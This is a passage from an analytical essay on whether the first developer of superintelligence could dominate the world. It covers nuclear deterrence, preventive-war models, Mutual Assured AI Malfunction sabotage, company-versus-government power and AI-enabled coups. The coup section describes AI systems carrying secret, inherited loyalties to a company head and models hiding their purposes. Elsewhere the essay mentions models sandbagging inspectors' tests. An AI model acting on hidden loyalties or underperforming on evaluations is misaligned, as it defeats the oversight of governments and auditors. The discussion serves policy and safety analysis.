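Most of these countermeasures depend on the defender having time to adopt them. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. By 2040 the technology would reach the level otherwise expected in 2130. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class missile submarines, which it expects to use into the 2080s. Before the last of these began its first patrol, sensing would be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of its service life.

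The tenfold figure is an assumption chosen to illustrate how slowly armed forces replace their equipment. The paper's evidence for it is modest. AI shows some promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, but nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. Such superconductors could make sensitive magnetic detectors easier to use at sea. A better detector would then have to go into thousands of drones or buoys. The same acceleration could also produce better decoys and quieter submarines, though mostly for the state that had the AI.

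Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether the leader turns AI progress into military advantage faster than the rival can adapt. If the leader is faster, there is a period in which the rival is vulnerable. Satellites and interceptors take years to build, and the rival can watch them appear, but better analysis of data the leader already collects would be nearly invisible. The greatest danger to a lagging state is therefore that the leader suddenly becomes able to find its forces using years of stored satellite images and intercepted signals.

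Fearon's argument is weakest against this kind of surprise. He is right that a defender has many options, but some, such as building new submarines, take years. Within days, a state can send more submarines to sea, drive its launchers out of their garages, launch on warning or let junior officers fire without orders from the capital. These measures would make a disarming strike much harder even during a short window, but they would also make accidental war more likely, and the state must know it is in danger to take them.

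Fearon also argues that no AI could break the laws of physics, predict a private coin toss or reliably forecast events that depend on countless unknown details. These limits are real, but they give submarines only partial protection. A captain who chooses a route by coin toss stops the enemy from predicting where the submarine will go, but not from detecting where it is. Edward Geist of RAND goes further, claiming that no computer could solve the problem of combining all the sensor data for a perfect strike, a claim Winter-Levy is reluctant to make. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. That is a good reason for humility about both Fearon's conclusion and Pimpale's.

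A more durable obstacle is that the attacker can never rehearse the thousands of steps in a first strike together against the real enemy. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. Suppose a leader thinks failure would be 50 times as bad as success would be good. The strike then makes sense only if the chance of success is above 98%, and the leader must be that confident in the AI's own estimate.

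### A threshold, and instability between equals

Experts disagree about how complete a strike has to be. Many academics think that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would be nearly worthless, because the remaining 10% could devastate the United States. The NIDS's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes an "optimistic" view that even a vulnerable arsenal deters, since a small chance of retaliation is frightening enough. American governments have long taken a different position, called damage limitation, that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Being able to limit damage might also make American threats more believable.

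Both positions imply a threshold, although they put it in different places. If a rival has 1,000 warheads and better AI reduces the number that would survive the leader's first strike from a hundred to ten, the leader probably still doesn't dare to attack. One further improvement, which reduces the expected number of survivors to 0.1, gives the leader a 90% chance of destroying every warhead. The gap in AI could therefore grow for years with little effect on what the leader can demand, and then a small further increase could let it demand far more.

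Nuclear deterrence bears on the reply that only the gap in AI capability between nations counts. A nuclear state with no advanced AI would be as far behind in AI as a state can be, yet it could keep its independence if the leader's systems could not find its submarines. Those systems would have to get better in absolute terms at searching an ocean or intercepting a warhead. There is still a gap between the leader's ability to find weapons and the rival's ability to hide them, but hiding depends on numbers, geography and quiet propellers as well as on AI. The gap between the two countries' AI systems could therefore double without changing the gap between finding and hiding.

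Pimpale thinks a state that could credibly disarm its rivals would have enormous bargaining power, even without attacking. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI describes such a state demanding tribute or annexing territory, although it expresses doubt that nuclear arsenals would prove so vulnerable. Pimpale also expects accurate, low-yield weapons to cut the death toll of a first strike from millions to tens of thousands. A lower toll would weaken the moral restraint that helped hold the United States back in the early nuclear age, but it depends on the attack going as planned and nobody retaliating.

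The reply also does not cover a danger between equals. If two states each have superintelligence able to disarm the other, whichever strikes first wins, even though there is no gap in capability between them.

A simple example shows how this could cause a war that neither state wants. Suppose neither suffers any damage if there is peace. If one strikes first, it suffers 5 units of damage from the victim's few surviving weapons, and the victim suffers 100. A state that waits risks suffering 100 units, so striking first reduces its expected damage once it thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 5%. If retaliation would instead do 80 units of damage to the attacker, the chance would have to exceed 80%. More capable AI on both sides could reduce the damage from retaliation from 80 units to 5 without changing the balance between them. It could also have the opposite effect if it helped both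 sides hide and protect their weapons.

Fearon thinks a planned surprise attack is unlikely and worries more about this mutual fear during a crisis. According to Rendall and colleagues, even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire. Weaker nuclear states would have the most reason to worry. Defense Priorities describes the concern that these states have an incentive to "go early and go massively" before they lose their weapons. A state that fears becoming this vulnerable may also attack the leader's AI projects beforehand.

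### Domination without a nuclear response

Nuclear threats are believable only over something worth the risk of national destruction, such as an invasion or the overthrow of the government, but not the loss of an export market. Fearon accepts that a state with better AI might seize marginal territory from a nuclear power that cared too little about it to escalate. A patient state with this lead could go further by taking many small steps, none of which would justify a nuclear war. The economist Thomas Schelling called this "salami tactics".

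Economic pressure could work in the same way. If a rival's factories, hospitals and power grid came to depend on the leader's AI, the leader could threaten to withdraw it. But such pressure can provoke war when it threatens something vital. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 after an American embargo cut off most of its oil. A nuclear state in a similar position might threaten to use its weapons, so the leader would have to limit its demands to avoid provoking such a threat. The leader could become much richer and more influential, but it could not impose its will on every matter.

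The end of the Soviet Union is the best historical test of how far nuclear weapons protect a state that is failing economically. It broke up in 1991 with tens of thousands of warheads, which were no use against a collapsing economy or republics that wanted independence. The United States became by far the strongest country and expanded NATO eastwards over Russian objections, but it never governed Russia. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States sent weapons and kept its own troops out, largely because it feared a nuclear war. Nuclear weapons therefore helped Russia resist American demands even though it was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been.

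Only nine states have their own nuclear weapons. Some others have an ally's promise to fight a nuclear war for them, but that is less believable than a state's promise to defend itself. A leader in superintelligence might therefore control most of the world's countries while a few nuclear powers resisted. AI might also make nuclear weapons easier to acquire, as Fearon fears, and more states could then resist.

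A political takeover is the hardest threat for nuclear deterrence to rule out, because people decide whether to retaliate. A government that the state with superintelligence had bribed, blackmailed or helped into power would not want to use its weapons against that state. Fearon concedes he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort another country's leaders, but he regards mass mind control as fanciful. He expects AI propaganda to leave people divided and distrustful rather than obedient. Winter-Levy finds that sanctions, cyberattacks and information campaigns have so far rarely forced nuclear states to give way on things they care about, which supports Fearon's view. But people ran all these efforts, so they are weak evidence of what a superintelligence could persuade a government to do.

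## Sabotage by rivals before the lead becomes decisive

A state that expects a rival's AI to overcome its nuclear deterrent can steal the rival's models, corrupt its training runs or bomb its data centres before that happens. The first developer of superintelligence would then dominate the world only if its rivals did not notice in time, chose not to act, or tried and failed.

### Why a declining state may fight

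War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so both could do better by agreeing on the division that war would probably produce. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why rational governments may fight anyway.

Governments have private knowledge of their own strength and determination, and reasons to hide or exaggerate both. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side an even chance. Japan could not correct the Russians by describing its army and plans, because they would have had no reason to believe the description, and revealing the plans might have ruined the plans. AI could lead to similar mistakes. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles, so the two sides may disagree about who is ahead.

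Governments may also fight even when they agree about their relative strength, because they cannot rely on each other's promises. A rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength. But both sides know the promise will be worthless once that state is dominant, as *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* treats this commitment problem as the more serious danger before one state develops superintelligence.

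In *War as a Commitment Problem*, the political scientist Robert Powell (2006) restates Fearon's model of such a war. Two states divide a prize every year. Let d be the share of the prize that war destroys for good, and Δ the amount by which the rising state's chance of winning is about to increase. A declining state that cares enough about the future attacks if

Δ × (1 − d) > d.

In the table, the prize is worth 100 a year.

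| Rising state's chance of winning, now and later | Share that war destroys | Declining state's yearly gain from fighting now | Most it can get each year after waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, then 70% | 20% | 40 | 44 |
| 50%, then 90% | 20% | 40 | 28 |
| 50%, then 90% | 40% | 30 | 46 |
| 50%, then 100% | 60% now, nothing later | 20 | 0 |

In the second row, war leaves 80 a year, and the declining state has an even chance of winning, so fighting now is worth 40 a year to it. If it waits, the rising state will have a 90% chance of winning and will accept no less than the 72 it could expect from a war, which leaves the declining state at most 28. The rising state could offer the entire prize for the first year as compensation, but the declining state would be satisfied only if it valued each year's benefits at less than about 83% of the previous year's.

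A more destructive war removes the motive to attack, as the third row shows. In this model, a state with an even chance of winning today never gains by attacking if war destroys more than a third of the prize, so nuclear war would hardly ever be worth starting. But Powell's condition assumes that war will be as destructive after the shift as before it. Superintelligence might let the leader win later with almost no destruction, as in the last row. The declining state then expects a fifth of the prize if it attacks now and nothing if it waits, so even a ruinous war looks better than waiting. A government therefore has a stronger reason to stop a rival from building superintelligence if it expects the technology to give that rival more complete dominance.

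Whether a rival attacks also depends on how fast the balance of power shifts. Fearon also studied states that bargain over something that is itself a source of military power, such as strategic territory. If each concession changes the balance only slightly, the weaker state makes one concession after another and never fights. Powell shows that if war destroys a fixed share d of the prize, the balance has to jump by at least d/(1 − d) to cause a war. If d is 20%, the jump has to be at least 25 percentage points. By analogy, a leader that advanced in small steps might gain a great deal without provoking an attack, while a sudden leap would provoke one if the rival saw it coming.

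The leader may be tempted to attack as well. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. In that case, he thought, the government would have to consider starting the war at the most favourable moment. An endless AI race could create the same temptation.

### When relative gains matter

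Powell's earlier paper, *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), models states that care only about how much they end up with themselves. Such states still worry about a rival's larger gains if the rival could use those gains against them by force. If every state would lose too much by starting a war, they stop worrying and cooperation becomes possible.

Suppose a deal to share AI technology would give the follower 10 and the leader 30. If the leader's extra wealth would make it 15 percentage points more likely to seize something worth 100 from the follower, the follower should refuse, because its expected loss of 15 exceeds its gain of 10. If nuclear deterrence rules out such a seizure, the follower should accept. The argument that only the gap matters is therefore strongest when the leader can use force. When it can't, a state may reasonably care more about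 what AI does for its own people than about its position relative to the leader.

### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI before China does. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the case for such a race is self-defeating. The paper accepts, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this.

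Military advantage is relative, so if AI improved armed forces only gradually, other states could start their own projects and keep up. A decisive advantage therefore requires an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap, large enough to overcome nuclear deterrence. But rivals who expect such a leap have a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeds. They might choose a limited strike, with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, and hope that the United States would not risk all-out nuclear war in response. Katzke and Futerman add that supporters of a race give rivals a motive to attack. Amodei, for example, wrote in 2024 of an "eternal 1991", a year Russian leaders associate with the collapse of the Soviet Union.

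They see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. Rivals might not understand what is at stake, but then the argument for racing them also fails. The project might stay secret, which they think is probably impossible at the necessary scale. Or rivals might believe they can win the race themselves, but then an American victory is far from certain.

The last of these describes the present fairly well. Chinese developers are only months behind, close enough to hope that copying and theft will keep them in the race. If the American lead is too short to frighten China, it is probably also too short for domination. The exception is a leap that surprises everyone, which could turn a close race into a decisive lead before anyone had planned an attack.

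### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues also expect rivals to sabotage any bid for sole control of superintelligence, and they want to use that threat as the basis for a stable system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Any state able to sabotage another's AI projects can take part. In practice, these are chiefly the United States, China and Russia. Each would deter the others from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. Research that people direct, even with AI assistance, would not count.

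The threats form an escalation ladder that begins with spying on the rival's project. A state could then sabotage training runs covertly, through insiders or malware, and later attack power supplies or cooling systems openly. If that failed, it could bomb data centres or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep such a conflict limited by explaining the ladder to one another, building data centres away from cities and accepting inspections.

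Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is named after mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM a state strikes first to stop a rival's project. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge this in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), where they compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They conclude that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, or even on the victim knowing who attacked, since an anonymous saboteur can still ruin a training run.

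A rival can gain from sabotage that only delays the leader's programme. If the United States is seven months ahead and an attack delays it by six, its lead shrinks to one month. But sabotage only gains time, whereas war in Powell's model permanently settles how the prize is divided. The rival would have to attack again whenever the lead grew again, and the leader would learn from each attack how to protect itself.

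In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates a chance of about 70% that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence. If China does expect this, Delaney gives a 60% chance that it delays American development by at least six months, and if it does, a 60% chance that the United States backs down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as described. The chance of sabotage that delays the United States by at least six months, whether or not it then backs down, is 42%. On these estimates, which are one person's judgement, the threat could upset a bid for domination without producing a stable peace.

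### Finding the moment to act

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford lists what makes nuclear deterrence work, starting with a clear red line, since a nuclear attack is unmistakable. AI has no similar line. A leader can keep adding chips and automating research in small steps, none of which looks like the start of a bid for domination. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis questions whether rivals could monitor progress and interrupt it in time. He argues that automated research might reach superintelligence within days or weeks.

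Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years, which is long enough to respond. They also argue that deterrence doesn't require an exact line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat by taking down the power grid. The comparison is weak because everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas companies already use AI for a growing share of their research, and an outsider would struggle to tell when the last human stopped contributing.

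Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real bids for domination were rare. Suppose there is a 2% chance in any year that the leader is making such a bid, and that a rival's spies would detect a real bid 90% of the time but wrongly report one in 5% of the other years. Just over a quarter of their alarms would then be real. A government might reasonably answer such an alarm with more spying or a cyberattack on a training run, but bombing a nuclear power's data centres on that evidence would be reckless.

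Inspections could improve the evidence. In work introduced by Political Violence at a Glance, the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that large, sudden shifts in power usually follow from a state's own decision to arm. If rivals could see that decision clearly, the threat of attack would deter it, so preventive wars result largely from uncertainty. Their argument supports the part of MAIM that depends on openness, but counts against relying on threats while each side hides its work.

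### Reaching the targets

In his RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr doubts the threat is believable. He thinks neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the most advanced AI requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground. They add that security at most AI companies is lax and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

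Both sides can be right, because the number of targets depends on what the saboteur wants to stop. Disabling a few of the largest sites might be enough to delay the training of the next model. But to stop a state from using a superintelligence it had already trained, the saboteur would have to find most of the chips able to run it. Sabotage is therefore much easier before the leader succeeds, which gives a worried rival another reason to act early.

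The leader can make early sabotage harder by spreading training over many sites or moving it into hardened bunkers. Delaney notes that this would take time and money, which might let China catch up anyway. Spreading out the sites would not easily protect against the most drastic attack Delaney considers, a few nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere. These could damage electronics and power grids across much of the United States and set back AI development by years. They would also damage hospitals, banks and water supplies, and the United States might well treat them as the start of a nuclear war.

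In an earlier RAND commentary, Mazarr and two colleagues objected that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI project as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well go ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that going ahead would still require costly defences, and that refusing to negotiate would reveal the state's intentions. The objection is a good one against MAIM as deterrence, but it does little to support the claim that the first developer wins, since a state whose project keeps failing under sabotage will not dominate anyone, even if the threat of sabotage didn't deter it.

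### Starting the war it is meant to prevent

The most serious criticism is that MAIM would make war more likely. Mazarr and his colleagues expect each side to watch the other with near paranoia, in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja agree that the danger is real but attribute it to the race itself. They argue that without MAIM, governments would have the same fears and fewer agreed ways of expressing them short of war.

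They are right that the motive for an attack doesn't come from any doctrine. But their remedy asks each state to avoid protecting its AI so heavily that rivals panic. Delaney says this could include choosing not to seek the highest level of cybersecurity. Weak security would also help thieves, and a leading state that expected to win would have the least reason to accept that weakness.

Mazarr proposes instead that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while dispersing and defending their own and keeping roughly level in capability. His proposal depends on his forecast that superintelligence will emerge unevenly, through many small steps, with no single moment that offers one state supremacy. The first developer would then gain no decisive lead, and MAIM would be unnecessary. But if the forecast is wrong, a state that thinks it is about to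 lose everything would have little reason to keep its promise.

So far neither government seems to expect a sudden, decisive shift. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and consider spreading AI through the economy as important as having the best model. Rendall and colleagues think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would lower the risk of preventive war for now. That could change if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States risked nuclear war to remove Soviet missiles that would have shifted the balance of power much less than superintelligence might. Taiwan adds to the danger because it has chip factories and China claims it.

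### American plans against China's bomb

The United States faced a decision of this kind in the early 1960s, a case Hendrycks and colleagues mention. President Kennedy feared a nuclear-armed China, and his officials considered sabotage, commando raids by Chinese Nationalists from Taiwan, and air strikes. In July 1963 his envoy Averell Harriman was in Moscow to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests. Harriman sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about action against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

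A 1964 State Department study argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify an attack, and that China could rebuild whatever the United States destroyed. That September, President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack by the United States alone. China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964. American analysts had expected it to contain plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, which they thought China could not yet produce in sufficient quantity. An attack based on their understanding of the programme might have missed an essential plant.

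The decision fits Powell's condition, because the expected shift was small and a war could have been very destructive. It also resembles the earlier American refusal to adopt Russell's proposal to threaten the Soviet Union with war. Neither case is much evidence of how a rival would act if it expected to lose its independence permanently. States have more often attacked programmes in countries without nuclear weapons, with mixed success. The Stuxnet malware destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium.

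### Chances of agreement

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper from June, models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Economic growth would be highest if both cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whichever choice the other makes, so both end up sabotaging. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of a preemptive strike, and finds that each makes the situation less stable. The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition usually helps cooperation by letting players punish cheating later. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that grow for both sides, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it.

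Katzke and Futerman believe these shared dangers already make the race a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if the other does too. Suppose each state gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, and a state that holds back alone gets 0. If racing alone is worth 4, each state should race whatever it expects the other to do. If racing alone is worth only 2, because the winner might lose control of its AI or provoke an attack, a state should hold back whenever it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. The disagreement is therefore partly about how dangerous it would be to win.

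Holding back also requires promises that a state can't easily break. Delaney suggests that the United States could train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any successor AI without the same rule. The AI itself would then enforce the promise. China would still have to verify the training, and the United States would have to accept an AI that could disobey its government.

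Diplomacy has not got nearly that far. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI. The American announcement also included a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the Axios article *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange was due by November. Such a channel could prevent some wars caused by misjudgement, because a government could use it to ask about a suspicious training run or explain that an attack by its AI was an accident. To reassure a state that fears a rival's future strength, the two governments would also have to agree on limits and let each other check them.

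## A company ahead of its own government

The dialogue between Washington and Beijing assumes that each government can control the AI developed on its territory. In the United States, private companies build the most advanced systems. The claim that superintelligence lets "the developer" dominate the world could therefore mean that a nation might get ahead of other nations, or that a company might get ahead of everyone, including its own government. If an American company built superintelligence and obeyed the US government, the United States might dominate the world, but the company would only be its supplier.

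For the company itself to dominate, it would also need a lead over its own government. It already has one, but only in AI development. Segal reports that the US government invested roughly $3.3 billion in nondefence AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, 33 times as much. The leading companies also understand their systems better than regulators do, so a breakthrough could catch the government unprepared. But the government can arrest the company's chief executive, and it controls the armed forces, the territory where the data centres stand, the courts that enforce the company's contracts and, through regulation, the electricity supply.

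The US government could order a US company to hand over its best model, whereas a foreign rival such as China would have to steal it or develop one to match. Suppose officials can use only released models, and the company keeps each new model to itself for three months. The company's best system is then 1.7 times as capable as the government's if capability doubles every four months, and 8 times as capable if it doubles every month. In either case, the gap would close as soon as the company obeyed an order to give officials access to its internal models.

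The government could also ask the company's competitors for help. The top American companies are at most a couple of months apart, so a company that wanted to overpower the state would have to pull well ahead of the others too, or stop them from helping.

The East India Company had the power of a state. In the early nineteenth century, it ruled much of India with an army of around 200,000 men, but it held its powers under a charter that Parliament could change. Parliament put it under a government board in 1784, removed its trading monopolies in 1813 and 1833, and ended its rule in 1858, after a rebellion that began among its Indian soldiers. The Company's directors and shareholders lived in Britain, within reach of the police, while its army was months away by sea. An AI company's staff and data centres are just as easy for the police to reach, but its software could attack the capital in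 seconds.

### What a government can do, and why it may fail

A government's mildest tool for controlling a company is procurement, where it can refuse to buy or buy only on certain conditions. It can also require a licence to train, release or export a system, as the United States already does for exports of advanced chips. Emergency powers go further. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can make companies accept defence contracts and fill them before other orders. The last resort is nationalisation. In 1946, for example, Congress gave a government commission ownership of nearly all the country's fissile material and the plants that produced it.

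Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect governments to become more involved as AI gains military and economic importance. They have seen no credible account of how light regulation could last. One alternative they consider is a national project, in which the US government races to build advanced AI and take control of its development worldwide. They rate the danger of a harmful and permanent political order as high under such a project, because whoever ran it might seize power.

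Courts can restrain a government that moves against a company. In April 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled eight weeks later that he had no authority to do so, and he returned them. If a company's AI doubled in capability every month, the AI would become almost four times as capable during a lawsuit of that length, even if the company lost.

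Speed is a problem even without a lawsuit. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the arrival of AGI. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to have it an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures, including the checks that stop a president from abusing emergency powers. A government that drops these checks to keep up with a company removes the danger of falling behind but creates a danger that the president will abuse those powers.

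Secrecy could prevent the government from acting at all, because officials may not know what an unreleased model can do. Inspectors could find out only if they could tell when a model was deliberately performing badly on their tests.

A government may also rely on a company too heavily to be able to confront it. If one company's AI ran tax collection, air defence and hospital records, switching it off would hurt the state before it hurt the company. The government can limit this danger by using several suppliers and keeping systems it can run itself, but both cost money and may mean using a worse model.

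The government may not want to restrain a company it sees as its champion against China. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration is among the critics who say regulation would make the United States lose ground to its competitors. They also cite research that traces much of the talk of a race to American sources, and much of the lobbying to the technology industry. Some of these people may sincerely believe what they say. Whether or not they do, the more a government fears falling behind another nation, the more freedom it is likely to give a domestic company that could overtake the government itself.

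### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In late 2025 and early 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons tested some of these powers. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that can exclude a company from defence work. According to Segal, it apparently did so to punish Anthropic and intimidate other technology companies. At the same time, Anthropic's Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran.

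Each side could hurt the other, but neither could force an agreement with the tools it used. The Pentagon's risk label threatened Anthropic's business but didn't give the Pentagon a model it could use as it liked. Anthropic could refuse terms it disliked but could not make the Pentagon accept its own. The use of Claude in Iran shows that the armed forces already depended to some extent on a supplier they had called a risk, though probably only temporarily, since Anthropic had close competitors.

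The Pentagon also used a fairly mild power when it blacklisted a supplier rather than seizing its data centres. The dispute is therefore weak evidence about what a government could do if it thought a company was about to become more powerful than the state. It is better evidence for Segal's conclusion that nobody has settled who decides how the government may use a private company's AI.

Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview that spring. No government tried to take control of the model, so the episode did not test whether a government or the company could compel the other.

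The US government decides whether Nvidia can sell advanced chips to China. Nvidia can lobby for permission, and the government has let it sell the H200, a powerful older chip, under certain conditions. A company that can persuade its government has influence over it, but this is far from domination, because the influence ends when the government changes its mind.

In China, the government is more clearly in charge of companies. Segal says their interests do not always match the state's, but the Communist Party sets long-term strategy and directs private companies towards it. He counts the stability of this relationship among China's advantages. This relationship makes a Chinese company less likely to get ahead of its government, but it would not stop someone inside the government from using the company's AI to take over.

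### Coups that need few people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a state, including an established democracy. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as developing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, and that can operate robots in place of soldiers. Even a dictator now needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. AI that replaced them would remove that check.

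Forethought identifies three ways in which this could make a coup easier, the first being an AI workforce that openly obeys one leader. A president might demand, as commander-in-chief, that military robots follow presidential orders. The robots might also be rushed into service during a crisis, before anyone had decided how they should respond to illegal orders. Even careful designers would struggle with a constitutional crisis in which a court and a president disagreed about the law.

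The second is secret loyalty. The head of an AI company could have its systems build a hidden allegiance into the next generation, which would pass it on to later ones. If the armed forces eventually used those systems, their army would answer to the company's head. Researchers have already trained models to hide their purposes, but as of April 2025 Forethought judged such deception basic and easy to discover. Secretly building a hidden allegiance into a major product would also have required many skilled people, but automated AI research would remove the need for them.

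The third is exclusive access to the most capable AI. Its owner might hack into the military's robots, secretly build weapons or plan a political campaign that no opponent could match. This route would not require the state to have automated its army. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, though coup attempts are rare in mature democracies.

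The least convincing route to power that Forethought describes for a company is secretly building an army. In its example, the company first raises trillions of dollars and builds a huge base of factories and robots. A government would notice this, although it might mistake the buildup for ordinary commerce and welcome the tax revenue. The company would then need to convert its factories to weapons production before officials reacted. Secret loyalties and hacking avoid this delay because they use weapons the state already has.

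A head of state is in at least as good a position to attempt a coup as a company's chief executive. Heads of state already have legal authority over the armed forces and could demand access to the best AI on national security grounds. So even if the government won its contest with the company, the country could still end up under one person's control. Forethought adds that if the country had meanwhile come to dominate other countries, the leaders of the coup could effectively control the rest of the world. That would require both events. If there were a 20% chance of one country dominating the others and a 10% chance of a few people taking over that country, and the two were independent, the chance of both would be 2%. They are probably not independent, since a sudden leap in AI would make both more likely.

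### Forethought's remedies

Forethought recommends rules that forbid AI systems from breaking the law, helping with a coup or inserting secret loyalties. Companies would write these rules into the documents that specify how their models should behave and into their contracts with governments. No one person should be able to command enough military AI to seize power. Outside auditors with access to the models' internal workings and training data would search for hidden objectives, and security measures would apply to senior executives as well as junior staff. Companies would also share their models' strongest general abilities with several independent groups, such as auditors and legislators, so that no small group had sole access to them.

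One recommendation is to develop military AI with several companies. Suppose that each company's AI has an independent 5% chance of carrying an undetected secret loyalty. If one company supplies the whole army, there is a 5% chance that the army secretly answers to someone else. If four companies each supply a quarter of it, the chance that all four quarters are disloyal is less than one in 100,000, but the chance that at least one is disloyal rises to about 19%. A disloyal quarter could be enough for a coup, so having several suppliers helps only if the loyal forces are able and ready to stop it quickly.

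A leader planning a coup might abolish these safeguards. Forethought accepts this but expects them to help anyway. A government can't change a supplier's terms of service on its own, and other powerful people would resist losing their access. Many leaders might also take an easy opportunity for a coup without ever having planned one. This last argument is the best of the three, and it implies that the safeguards must be in place before the opportunity arises, when the danger will still seem remote and the lost productivity will be obvious.

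### One project or many

Forethought wants to avoid a single national AI project unless other dangers make it necessary. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) study the same choice for RAND in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, but focus mainly on how it would affect relations between countries. They reviewed existing research, interviewed 26 specialists and wrote eight scenarios. Several developers race closely to build AGI in four of the scenarios, and one developer leads in the other four.

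| Result | Several developers in a close race | One leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains power | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| American adversaries gain power | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| The United States and its adversaries both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Development stops | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

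In the first scenario, companies and laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all develop AGI. The United States and its allies gain the most because they adopt it quickly and restrict their adversaries' access to chips. Defensive uses of AGI keep pace with offensive ones, so no country can quickly overturn the military balance. In the "Cold War 2" scenario, AGI remains so expensive that only large companies and states can build it. The United States and China end up with roughly equal systems, and the United States loses its economic and military edge.

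In "The Wild Frontier", private groups come closest to getting ahead of governments. AGI turns out to be cheap, or someone steals or publishes the models, so companies, criminals and political radicals all have it. Governments exhaust their resources responding to these groups and lose power, but no group dominates because they all have similar technology.

"The Corked Bottle" begins with an AI accident that damages critical infrastructure. The leading countries sign a treaty limiting development, but the United States and China secretly continue to fund it at a slower pace.

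Pavel and colleagues call centralisation a crucial determinant of the result, but their scenarios cannot establish this, because the same four results appear in both columns of the table. The United States can gain or lose whether there is one leading developer or many. Pavel and colleagues chose the scenarios for their large consequences, not their likelihood, and say the scenarios are not predictions. The scenarios do show how much the result depends on other assumptions, such as the cost of AGI, whether defence keeps up with attack, and whether allies cooperate on chips.

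Pavel and colleagues also point out that strict controls on chips, or on who may develop AI, could leave only a few leading states and companies in the field. Such controls might extend America's lead over China, but they might also strengthen the leading US company against its own government, which would have fewer other companies to turn to if that company defied it.

### If nobody controls the system

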